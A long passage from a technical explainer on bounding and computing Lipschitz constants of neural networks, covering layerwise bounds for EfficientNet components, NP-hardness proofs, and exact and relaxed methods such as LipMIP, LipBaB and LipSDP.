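Here μ and σ are the channel's stored mean and standard deviation, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The shifts μ and β cancel, as biases do, so the layer's constant is the largest value of |γ|/√(σ² + ε) over all channels.

A channel that hardly varied during training has a small σ and therefore a large constant. With γ = 1, σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00001, the constant is about 95. It approaches 316 as σ goes to zero, and raising ε to 0.001 would limit it to about 32. An unusual image may change the channel far more than any training image did, and the layer then magnifies that change, so the large constant isn't always an artefact of the bound.

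Part of it can be an artefact of bounding the layers separately, though. Suppose a linear step multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and batch normalisation then divides them by 10 and 0.1. Together the two layers leave the input unchanged, so their joint constant is 1. But each layer has a norm of 10, so multiplying their separate bounds gives 100. Merging batch normalisation into the preceding convolution before computing the bound avoids this. The merge multiplies each output channel's weights by γ/√(σ² + ε).

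Pooling layers shrink the image by replacing each window of pixels with one number. Averaging N values has a Euclidean constant of 1/√N if the windows don't overlap. Scaman and Virmaux give a constant of 1 for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, but for Euclidean length this also requires windows that don't overlap. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, one pixel can be the largest in four windows at once. Changing it then changes four outputs by the same amount, so the Euclidean length of the output change is twice that of the input change.

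### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + φ(x). If φ has Lipschitz constant L, the block has a constant of at most 1 + L. Like AutoLip's sums, this bound doesn't account for cancellation between the two branches, so it is never below 1.

Luo and colleagues prove a general path rule for bounding networks whose branches split and rejoin by addition. One multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and adds the products. Two skip blocks in a row have four paths, which give 1 + L₁ + L₂ + L₁L₂. This equals (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂), so one can also bound each block and multiply. The two bounds are equal whenever the path rule supplies the constant of each block, because multiplying out the product gives one term per path, although the survey calls the product significantly tighter. The product is quicker to compute. EfficientNet-B0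 has nine skip connections, so the product needs nine factors instead of 512 combinations of branches.

### Swish

Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid: swish(x) = x·s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sigmoid's slope is s(x)·(1 − s(x)), a product of two numbers that add up to 1, so it is at most 1/4. The slope of swish is

s(x) + x·s(x)·(1 − s(x))

Luo and colleagues show that the derivative of swish is largest at x ≈ 2.40, where it is about 1.0998. Swish can therefore slightly increase the difference between two inputs, unlike ReLU.

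EfficientNet-B0 has 16 blocks. The first applies swish once on its main route, and the other 15 apply it twice. The network also applies swish once before the blocks and once after them, so the longest route passes through 1 + 1 + 15 × 2 + 1 = 33 swishes. Since 1.1³³ is about 23, the activations alone can make the bound 23 times larger than it would be with ReLU. The squeeze-and-excitation layers contain another 16 swishes, on side branches.

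### Squeeze-and-excitation

A squeeze-and-excitation layer scales each channel by an amount that depends on the image. It first averages each channel over all positions. Two small dense layers, with a swish between them and a sigmoid at the end, turn these averages into one number between 0 and 1 per channel, called a gate. The layer then multiplies every value in a channel by that channel's gate.

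As Scaman and Virmaux note, a product of two varying quantities is not Lipschitz. For example, if a feature u is gated by another feature w, the output is u·s(w), where s is the sigmoid. At w = 0, its slope with respect to w is u/4, which grows without limit as u grows. Swish is also a product, but its slope stays bounded because both factors depend on the same number and the sigmoid flattens out as that number grows.

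A finite constant requires a limit on the features. Suppose that none exceeds B in absolute value. For two inputs x and x′ with gates g and g′, the change in the output splits into two parts:

g·x − g′·x′ = g·(x − x′) + (g − g′)·x′

The first part is no larger than the input change, because the gates are at most 1. For the second, let each channel have N positions, and let W₁ and W₂ be the matrices of the two dense layers. Averaging divides the Euclidean length of a change by at least √N. The dense layers, the swish and the sigmoid then multiply it by at most ‖W₁‖, 1.1, ‖W₂‖ and 1/4. Finally, multiplying the gate change by a channel of N values, each at most B, contributes a factor of at most √N·B. The two factors of √N cancel, which leaves

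L ≤ 1 + 0.275·B·‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖

Every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the first limit on absolute values is 1. At each linear layer, the new limit is at most the old one times the largest row sum of absolute weights, plus the largest absolute bias. Neither swish nor a gate can increase a number's absolute value.

These limits tend to grow with depth, so the bound grows much faster than an ordinary product. If B starts at 2 and doubles with each block, the 16 constants contain the factors 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2¹⁶, which multiply to 2¹³⁶, or about 10⁴¹.

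### Why self-attention has no global constant

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use self-attention, where each patch's output is a weighted average over all patches. Softmax computes the weights from products of the patches' features, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

Two patches with one feature each, x₁ and x₂, are enough to show the problem. If all the weight matrices equal 1, the first patch's output is p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂, with p = s(x₁² − x₁x₂). At x₁ = 0, its slope with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + x₂²/4. The slope is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and about 2,500 for x₂ = 100, and it keeps growing with x₂, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

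A limit on the inputs again gives a finite but large bound. Luo and colleagues quote a result by Hu and colleagues that multiplies n(n + 1), for n patches, by the square of the largest allowed input length. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 patches has 196 patches, so n(n + 1) alone is 38,612. EfficientNets don't use self-attention.

### From logits to probabilities

The last step is softmax. Let p be the probability of one class. It rises with the class's own logit at the rate p(1 − p), and it falls with the logit of another class at the rate p·q, where q is that class's probability. Now suppose that no logit changes by more than d. The worst case raises the class's own logit by d and lowers all the others by d. Since the other probabilities add up to 1 − p, the rates add up to

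p(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p) ≤ 1/2

So one probability changes by at most d/2, where d is the largest change in any logit. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax as a whole also has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 when changes in the logits and probabilities are measured by Euclidean length. They note that earlier papers gave 1 for both softmax and the sigmoid, which is a valid bound but larger than necessary.

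The bound has a sharper form for large d. The class's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), can change by at most 2d, and p is the sigmoid s of its log-odds. For an input change of 2d, the sigmoid changes most when its input moves from −d to d, so the probability changes by at most s(d) − s(−d) = tanh(d/2). This is close to d/2 for small d and always below 1.

### The bound for an EfficientNet

A typical block of EfficientNet-B0 consists of a 1 × 1 convolution that adds channels, a depthwise convolution, a squeeze-and-excitation layer and a second 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the channels again. Batch normalisation follows each convolution, and swish follows the first two. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the norms of the convolutions merged with their batch normalisation, and S is the squeeze-and-excitation constant, the block's constant is at most

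1.1·a₁ · 1.1·a₂ · S · a₃

with 1 added if the block has a skip connection. The first block lacks the first convolution and its swish.

The table follows a change of one grey level in one MNIST pixel through the network. Enlarging the digit and copying it into three channels gives the change a Euclidean length of about 13.9/255, or 0.054. The norms are illustrative, not taken from a trained network. In the first case, every convolution and the final dense layer have norm 1, and S is 1, as if the gates never changed. In the second, these norms and S are all 2. For comparison, Grishina and colleagues found norms between 1.2 and 16.3 for ResNet18's convolutions, without batch normalisation.

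| After | Skip connections | Bound with norms of 1 | Bound with norms of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging and copying | 0 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| First convolution | 0 | 0.060 | 0.12 |
| Block 1 | 0 | 0.066 | 1.1 |
| Blocks 2–3 | 1 | 0.18 | 410 |
| Blocks 4–5 | 1 | 0.47 | 160,000 |
| Blocks 6–8 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| Blocks 9–11 | 2 | 16 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Blocks 12–15 | 3 | 210 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Block 16 | 0 | 260 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |
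| Last convolution | 0 | 290 | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Averaging over 7 × 7 positions | 0 | 41 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Dense layer (logits) | 0 | 41 | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Softmax (one probability) | 0 | 20 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |

Even with norms of 1 throughout, the d/2 bound on how much a single grey level can change a probability is 20, which is vacuous because a probability can't change by more than 1. The bound is this large mainly because of the skip connections, which raise the constant from 1.21 to 2.21 in each of the nine blocks that have one. Without the skip connections, the final bound would be about 0.09. An entrant for the prize can choose the weights, so they could keep these nine constants close to 1 by making the weights of the last convolution in each block very small.

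In the first case, where the logits can change by up to 41, the sharper softmax formula limits the change in a probability to tanh(20.4), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ less than 1.

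## Why ReLU makes the exact maximum hard to compute

For the two-pixel network of the earlier comparison of product bounds,

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) − 2·ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂)

the weights alone give a bound of 10, but the steepest slope is 6 because no image turns both ReLUs on. With two units, checking this takes a line of algebra. With 60 units there are 2⁶⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10¹⁸, and no known method avoids a very long search for every such network.

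### One linear function for each activation pattern

An activation pattern is the record of which ReLU units are on and which are off for a given image. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Scaman and Virmaux write its Jacobian by putting a diagonal matrix in the place of each ReLU layer:

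J = W_K · D_(K−1) · W_(K−1) · … · D₁ · W₁

Each D has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. In the example there is only one such matrix. If its diagonal entries are a₁ and a₂, the Jacobian is

J = (6a₁ + 4a₂, 3a₁ + 2a₂)

The first unit is on when 2x₁ + x₂ is above 2, and the second is on when 2x₁ + x₂ is below 1.

| Units on | Images | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
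|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2x₁ + x₂ between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 2x₁ + x₂ > 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Second only | 2x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | none | 10 | 5 |

The exact ℓ1 constant is therefore 6, so changing one pixel by one grey level moves the output by at most 6/255, or about 0.024. The bound computed from the weights alone is looser, at 0.039.

The same rule holds for any ReLU network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exact Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the Jacobian over all activation patterns that some region of inputs produces.

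Checking a single pattern is easy. Once the pattern is fixed, the input to every unit is a linear function of the pixels, so "this unit is on" is one linear inequality. A linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, can tell whether any image satisfies all the inequalities at once. The trouble is the number of patterns. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most

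C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For 100 units and 5 inputs this is about 79 million, which a computer can work through. For 100 units and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur, about 10³⁰. Each further layer can cut every region into pieces again.

One can also skip the check and maximise over all combinations of zeros and ones, including those that no image produces. Scaman and Virmaux point out that this still gives a sound bound. In the example, the bound is again 10.

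### Patterns that exist only at a kink

Activation patterns also explain why PyTorch gives the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) a slope of 2 at zero instead of 1. On either side of zero, exactly one of the two ReLUs is on, and the slope is 2 − 1 = 1. At zero, PyTorch treats both as off. That pattern has slope 2, but it occurs only at a single point, so the function's output never changes at that rate.

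Jordan and Dimakis exclude such cases with a condition they call general position. For any k units, the inputs that put all k at their kinks must either form a set with k fewer dimensions than the input space or not exist. With two pixels, this means that each unit's kinks lie along lines, two units' kinks meet only at isolated points, and three units' kinks never all meet at one point. Under this condition, any point where k units are at their kinks borders regions with all 2ᵏ combinations of those units being on or off, so whichever combination the software picks there, it gets the slope of a real region. The function above violates the condition because its two kinks coincide in a one-dimensional space.

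Adding small random numbers to the biases almost surely separates coinciding kinks, but hand-written weights can easily violate the condition. Any network with more units than pixels and no biases also violates it, because an all-black image puts every unit at its kink. The resulting error can make a computed maximum too large but not too small, because the slopes of the real regions are always among those the chain rule can return. Upper bounds therefore remain valid, but a lower bound computed from the gradient at one image is not guaranteed to hold if that image lies on a kink.

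### Why two layers are already hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of search problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. For Lipschitz constants, the translation builds a network whose constant determines the answer to the original problem.

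Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for a network with two linear steps and one layer of ReLUs between them. They start from the problem of minimising a concave quadratic function over the corners of a hypercube. The connection is easiest to see for a network with one output. Let vᵢ be the list of weights that feed unit i, multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. The gradient is the sum of the vᵢ for the units that are on, and its squared length is

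Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where each aᵢ is 1 or 0 and vᵢ · vⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is a convex quadratic function of the on/off variables, and maximising it is the same as minimising its negative, which is concave. If the rows of the first weight matrix are linearly independent, every pattern occurs, so the search covers every corner of the hypercube. One cannot settle the units one at a time, because turning a unit on may lengthen the gradient or shorten it, depending on which other units are on.

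The ℓ1 constant, which fits the one-pixel question, avoids this difficulty. If every pattern occurs, the steepest slope for a given pixel comes from turning on either all the units that contribute positively to it or all those that contribute negatively, whichever total is larger in absolute value. Finding it takes one pass through the weights. But Froese and colleagues prove that the two-layer problem is NP-hard for every p-norm, including ℓ1. For ℓ1, the hard part is working out which patterns an image can produce.

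The proof starts from a puzzle about a graph, which is a set of vertices with edges between some pairs of them. Each vertex has one of k colours, and the task is to choose one vertex of each colour, with an edge between every two chosen vertices. The network has one input per colour, and each input's value represents a vertex. The vertices get numbers such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. For instance, only 2 and 8 add up to 10.

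Three ReLUs can make a narrow spike, a function that is 0 except on a short interval, where it rises to 1 and falls back. The network has one spike for each vertex, at that vertex's number, and one for each edge, at the sum of its two vertices' numbers. The network outputs the sum of all the spikes. If the inputs encode a correct solution, k vertex spikes and k(k − 1)/2 edge spikes reach their peaks, and the output equals T = k + k(k − 1)/2. If the puzzle has no solution, at least one of these spikes is missing for every input.

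Froese and colleagues turn this difference in height into a difference in slope by adding an input that shifts all the others at once. If the puzzle has a solution, all T spikes rise together just before their peaks, and the slope for the extra input there is 8T². If it has no solution, no slope can exceed 8T² − 8. With three colours, T is 6, so the ℓ1 constant is at least 288 in the first case and at most 280 in the second.

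This network needs only k + 1 inputs, so the proof also shows that having few inputs doesn't make the problem easy. For a network with K linear steps, at most n units per layer and d inputs, listing every region takes time that grows roughly as n^((K−1)d). Froese and colleagues show that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no method can keep d out of the exponent of n, so none can run in 2ᵈ times a fixed power of the network's size. The hypothesis is the widely held assumption that certain logic puzzles take time exponential in their number of true-or-false variables. It also implies that listing all the regions is close to the best possible method for networks of a fixed depth.

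If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. In the proof, the network's first layers extract the digits of one number, and the later layers treat each digit as a separate input. This requires a number with many digits, so the proof doesn't apply to a stored pixel, which has only 256 levels.

### Approximation is hard too

Jordan and Dimakis show that even approximating the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants is hard. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed factor, such as two, of the exact value, and the factor that such a method can guarantee must grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

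They translate the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. This is one of the hardest problems to approximate. The network for the ℓ1 constant works as follows:

1. Each vertex has one input, which a pair of ReLUs limits to the range from −1 to 1.
2. Each vertex also has a ReLU unit that is on only if the vertex's own input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1.
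3. One extra input feeds all of these units, with weights such that every unit that is on adds the same amount to the slope for that input.

The units of two neighbouring vertices can never be on together, because each needs its own input near 1 and the other's near −1. The vertices whose units are on therefore form an independent set, and suitable inputs can produce any independent set. The steepest slope is proportional to the size of the largest independent set. For three vertices in a row, the units at the two ends can be on together, so the steepest slope is twice what one unit contributes. The extra input is unnecessary for the ℓ∞ constant, because without it each unit that is on adds 1 to the sum of the absolute partial derivatives.

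All the relevant inputs lie between −1 and 1, and rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 doubles every slope. The result therefore also applies to networks whose inputs are restricted to valid pixel values.

Froese and colleagues show that for networks with three linear steps, it is NP-hard even to approximate the Lipschitz constant within a fixed factor, however large. It is already NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network ever produces a positive output. If we apply another ReLU to that output, the new network always returns 0 when the original output is never positive, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. A method that approximates the constant within any fixed factor must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it could be used to decide whether the original output is ever positive.

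These results apply to any bound that can be computed in polynomial time, including the product bound. Every such bound is far too large for some networks, unless some widely believed assumptions in computer science are false.

### An easier case for the ℓ1 norm

Some restricted networks, such as input-convex networks, avoid part of this difficulty. In an input-convex network, every weight after the first layer is zero or positive, so the output is a convex function of the input. Because no outgoing weight is negative, units cannot cancel each other by contributing to the output with opposite signs. Engineers use these networks in optimal control, for example.

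For a two-layer network of this kind, one can move the outgoing weights into the first layer, so that each unit has only a list of incoming weights wᵢ. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, describe the Lipschitz constant as the size of the largest sum one can get by adding up any selection of the wᵢ. The size of a sum is its dual norm, which is the largest absolute entry for the ℓ1 constant and the Euclidean length for the Euclidean constant.

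If three units have weights (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, −3), adding the first and third gives (4, −2), which has length √20, or about 4.5. No other selection gives a longer sum, but we have to compare the selections to be certain. The largest absolute entry in any sum is easier to find. The positive and negative weights add up to 4 and −1 for pixel 1, and to 3 and −3 for pixel 2, so the ℓ1 constant is 4.

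This shortcut works because some input turns on exactly the right units. If pixel 1 grows without limit while pixel 2 stays fixed, every unit with a positive weight for pixel 1 eventually turns on and every unit with a negative weight turns off, whatever the biases are. But pixel 1 may need a value far above 1 for this to happen, so for real images the result is a sound bound that may not be the exact maximum.

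Froese and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 constant of an input-convex network over all real inputs takes polynomial time to compute, at any depth. For the Euclidean constant, Das and colleagues prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, the number of inputs must again appear in the exponent of the running time, even for two-layer input-convex networks. The same holds for every other p-norm with a fixed rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. This settled a question that Froese and others had posed in 2025. Several groups solved it independently, and an AI system found its own proof for the Euclidean case.

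The logits of an ordinary classifier are not convex functions of the image, because trained layers contain both positive and negative weights. The ℓ1 shortcut therefore does not apply to them directly.

### What the hardness results leave open

An NP-hardness proof shows that no method is both correct and fast for every network unless every problem in NP has a fast method. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard. The proofs use networks full of narrow spikes that encode a graph, and a network trained on digits may not resemble them.

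To prove that a network's constant is at least some number, it is enough to present one image and the gradient there, which anyone can check quickly. But proving that the constant is at most some number requires ruling out every steeper pattern, a task that Jordan and Dimakis note is coNP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that such problems do not always have short proofs. So for some networks, a true statement such as "no pixel has a slope above 5" probably has no proof of manageable length.

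The maximum is often easier to compute over a small region around one image than over all possible images. Most units stay on or stay off throughout a small region, so only the few that can switch add to the number of patterns. The exact algorithms use this.

### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis turned the search over patterns into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial software can often solve one in far less time than the worst case would take. Their method, LipMIP, computes exact ℓ1 and ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants over any region defined by linear inequalities.

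It first calculates a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input z of every ReLU, given the allowed pixel values. If l is positive or u is negative, the unit is always on or always off. Every other unit gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1. One way to tie a to the state of the unit is to require

l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

This forces z to be at least 0 when a is 1 and at most 0 when a is 0. The program also encodes backpropagation, which computes the gradient backwards from the output and multiplies it by a at each ReLU. Four linear inequalities can express this product because a is either 0 or 1. The program thus contains an image, its activation pattern and its gradient, and the solver looks for the combination with the largest gradient norm.

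In the two-pixel example, the quantity to maximise is 6a₁ + 4a₂, the slope for pixel 1. The constraints allow a₁ = 1 only if 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, and a₂ = 1 only if 2x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so a₁ and a₂ cannot both be 1. The maximum is therefore 6, at a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.

Letting each a take any value between 0 and 1 leaves an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve and gives an upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis call this version LipLP. In the example, an image with 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 then permits a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1/2, and the bound is 8. This is better than the 10 from the weights because the program partly accounts for which units can be on together.

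To test the method on images, Jordan and Dimakis trained networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST. The networks had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. For the ℓ1 constant, the regions contained all inputs within ℓ1 distance 0.1 or 0.2 of a centre, so a single pixel could change by up to about 25 or 51 grey levels. LipMIP took between 4 and 5 seconds on average. The table compares other estimates with LipMIP's exact values.

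| Method | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at 1,000 random points | 44% too low | 35% too low |
| Statistical estimate from 512,000 gradients | 38% too low | 27% too low |
| LipLP | 43% too high | 33% too high |
| Product of operator norms | 961% too high | 891% too high |

Even the largest of half a million sampled gradients was far below the steepest slope, so one can conclude little from sampling when an image has 784 pixels. The regions were centred on random points in the space of all images, so they contained static rather than digits. The exact values might be quite different near a real 1 or 7.

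The comparison also included LipSDP, a tighter bound for Euclidean length, which came out 16,147% too high at distance 0.1. Most of the excess comes from Jordan and Dimakis multiplying the Euclidean bound by √784 = 28 to convert it. The conversion is unnecessary because a Euclidean bound is already valid for the ℓ1 constant. Without the factor of 28, the bound would be about 5.8 times the true value.

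The ℓ∞ constant took longer to compute, averaging 69 seconds for regions in which every pixel could change by up to 0.1. The time varied widely between regions, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. The product bound was 213% too high for these regions.

A solver for mixed-integer programs gradually lowers an upper bound, so one can stop it at any time and still have a valid bound. The time saved by stopping early depends on the accuracy one wants. On random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units, LipLP took 0.02 seconds and gave a bound 5.5 times the true value. LipMIP took 133 seconds to get within a factor of about two, 356 seconds to get within 10%, and only 7 more to find the exact value.

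With exact values, researchers can also measure how training changes a network's Lipschitz constant without estimation error. In experiments with two-dimensional data, Jordan and Dimakis found that the constant rose during training. Penalising large squared weights raised it further, although many people would expect this to make a network smoother. Training on adversarial examples kept it lowest. Making the network wider raised the exact constant only a little, while the error of the fast estimates kept growing.

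Jordan and Dimakis do not expect LipMIP to work for large modern image classifiers. They recommend it for small networks and as a standard for judging faster methods.

### Branch and bound

Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) instead use branch and bound, which searches a large set of options by splitting it into parts and discarding those that cannot contain the best one. Their algorithm, LipBaB, handles any p-norm and can also compute global constants. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends it from ReLU to every piecewise linear activation, including max-pooling. On the four ReLU networks for which the LipBaB paper gives exact constants, ExLipBaB's results match to more than ten decimal places.

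The algorithm begins with the whole region of inputs and works out which units can be both on and off within it. Such a unit has an unknown slope between 0 and 1. Multiplying the weight matrices with these ranges in place of exact slopes gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. The largest absolute values in these ranges form a matrix whose norm is an upper bound for the region. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

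1. Take the region with the largest upper bound.
2. Pick an undecided unit in the earliest layer that has one, and split the region into the part where the unit is on and the part where it is off.
3. Drop any part that contains no inputs, and compute an upper bound for each of the others.
4. If a part has no undecided units left, compute its exact Jacobian. The norm is a lower bound on the constant of the whole network.
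5. Discard every part whose upper bound is below the best lower bound so far.

In the two-pixel example, both units are undecided at first, and the slope for pixel 1 is between 0 and 10. The algorithm first splits the inputs by whether the first unit is on or off. Where it is on, the second unit must be off, and the slope is exactly 6. Where it is off, the slope is at most 4, so the algorithm discards that part without splitting on the second unit and returns 6 as the maximum.

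At every stage, the true constant lies between the best lower bound and the largest remaining upper bound, so one can stop the search early and keep both bounds. In the worst case, the search still has to visit an exponential number of regions.

Splittgerber trained small networks on three tabular datasets and computed their global Euclidean Lipschitz constants. The datasets were abalone (shellfish), wine quality (chemical measurements of wines) and bike sharing (bicycle rentals). Besides ReLU, the experiments used MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs and so keeps all of them. The layerwise bound is the ordinary product bound.

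| Data | Inputs | Hidden layers | Activation | Layerwise bound | Exact constant | Time for the exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9 | 16, 16 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone | 9 | 16, 16 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 4.49 | 358 seconds |
| Wine quality | 11 | 12, 12 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine quality | 11 | 12, 12 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.79 | 2.4 seconds |
| Bike sharing | 13 | 20, 16, 8 | ReLU | 30,848 | 10,802 | 39,283 seconds |
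| Bike sharing | 13 | 20, 16, 8 | MaxMin | 13,145 | unknown | unfinished after 24 hours |

For these small networks, the product bound was between 1.3 and 3.4 times the exact constant. The running time is hard to predict. The wine network took longer than the abalone network, although it has 24 ReLUs and the abalone network has 32. The bike network has 44 and took almost 11 hours. Splittgerber suspects that the difficulty of the data matters more than the size of the network, because complicated data lead to a function with more linear pieces.

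An even smaller experiment used networks that had learned the absolute value function, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Over 20 training runs with ReLU, the exact Lipschitz constant averaged 1.15, close to the function's own constant of 1, while the layerwise bound, which is computed from the weights, averaged 3.12.

Knowing the exact constant can also expose errors in other methods. In theory, LipSDP always gives an upper bound, but on the bike network with ReLU it returned 5,895, well below the true constant of 10,802. Its numerical solver had failed to converge properly.

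Splittgerber also tried to speed up the search by first computing the gradient at 5 million grid points to get a starting lower bound. On the wine network with ReLU, this took under 3 seconds and found a slope of 1.677, about 4% below the exact 1.74. The algorithm then had far fewer regions to keep in memory but needed just as many steps, since almost all the work went into proving that no steeper slope existed. Sampling came close to the true maximum here, unlike in the MNIST experiments, presumably because 11 inputs are much easier to cover than 784.

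Restricting the inputs reduced the computing time much more. For a larger wine network with two hidden layers of 24 units and a sorting activation, the global constant was 4.23 and took about 6 minutes to compute. When every input was restricted to between −0.1 and 0.1, the constant was 3.32 and took 5 seconds. For inputs between −0.4 and 0.4, it was 4.12 and took 136 seconds.

All of these networks have at most 13 inputs, and none works on images. Splittgerber doubts that branch and bound can handle any but the smallest convolutional networks unless it uses their structure, in which the same few weights recur at every position. EfficientNets raise a more basic problem because the slope of their activation function, Swish, changes continuously with its input, so there is no finite list of activation patterns to search.

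## Methods that give tighter bounds

Exact search has so far handled networks with a few dozen ReLU units. The product bound works for networks of any size but can be many times too large. Methods between these extremes give looser bounds than exact search but take less time to compute. Many of them measure input changes by Euclidean length, so their bounds hold for a one-pixel change but may overstate its effect. Bounding each entry of the Jacobian bounds the ℓ1 constant directly.

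### LipSDP

The product bound uses only the fact that a layer of ReLUs never makes a change longer. LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, uses a stronger fact about each unit. If a ReLU's input changes by d between two images, its output changes by some amount e between 0 and d. So e and d − e never have opposite signs, and

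e·(d − e) ≥ 0

whether d is positive or negative.

Take a network with one hidden layer, a first weight matrix W₁ and a second weight matrix W₂. Between two images, the pixels change by Δx, the units' inputs by d = W₁Δx, and their outputs by e, so the network's output changes by W₂e. LipSDP gives each unit a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest number ρ such that

‖W₂e‖² + 2·Σᵢ λᵢeᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖²

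for all Δx and all e. For any two actual images, no term in the sum is negative, so dropping the sum leaves ‖W₂e‖² ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖². Hence √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Here e may be any list of numbers, including output changes that no pair of images can produce. This makes the bound looser but much easier to compute. Because there are no side conditions left, the inequality is equivalent to a certain matrix having no positive eigenvalue. This matrix has the blocks −ρI and W₁ᵀT in its top row and TW₁ and W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T in its bottom row, where T is the diagonal matrix of the weights λᵢ. Its entries are all linear in ρ and the λᵢ, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard software can find the global minimum.

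The method works well on this network with one pixel:

f(x) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x)

The two units' outputs partly cancel. The slope is never larger than 1, but the product bound and the absolute-weight bound are both 2. Both units' inputs change by the same amount d = −Δx. With both weights λ set to 1, the left side of LipSDP's inequality becomes

(e₁ − e₂)² + 2e₁(d − e₁) + 2e₂(d − e₂) = d² − (e₁ + e₂ − d)²

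This is at most d², so ρ = 1 and LipSDP gives the exact constant.

LipSDP improves the bound much less for the two-pixel network of the earlier sections, 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) − 2·ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂). It gives √125, or about 11.2, while the product bound is 11.4 and the true Euclidean constant is √45, or about 6.7. LipSDP's matrix does not include the biases, and no method that ignores them can give a tighter bound here, because with other biases the network could have the gradient (10, 5), whose length is √125.

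Fazlyab and colleagues judge their bounds partly against the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For the two-pixel network, this norm is ‖W₂W₁‖ = √125, well above the true constant. The norm is a lower limit for bounds from methods that ignore the biases, so a bound close to it may still be far from the true constant.

LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant, but one can adapt it to changes in a single pixel j by replacing W₁ with its j-th column. This works because all p-norms of a one-pixel change are equal. For the two-pixel network, this gives 10 for pixel 1 and 5 for pixel 2, the same as multiplying the absolute weights. For an MNIST classifier, the largest of the 784 results for a class bounds the ℓ1 constant of that class's logit, but this requires solving 784 semidefinite programs.

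For deeper networks, the matrix has a block for the pixels and one for each hidden layer. Fazlyab and colleagues handle convolutions by writing them out as ordinary matrices. On a nine-core computer, computing the bound took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000 units. To bound deeper networks, they cut each network into short pieces, bounded each piece with LipSDP and multiplied the results. With pieces of five layers, this took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each. Cutting makes the bound somewhat looser, because it multiplies bounds at every cut, as the product bound does at every layer.

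LipSDP also covers other activations. If an activation's slope lies between α and β, the inequality for one unit becomes (e − αd)(βd − e) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues assume that α is not negative, which excludes the swish function used in EfficientNets, because its slope falls to about −0.1. The inequality also holds for negative α, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) gives a version that allows such activations. An EfficientNet's squeeze-and-excitation layers would still need separate treatment, because they multiply features together.

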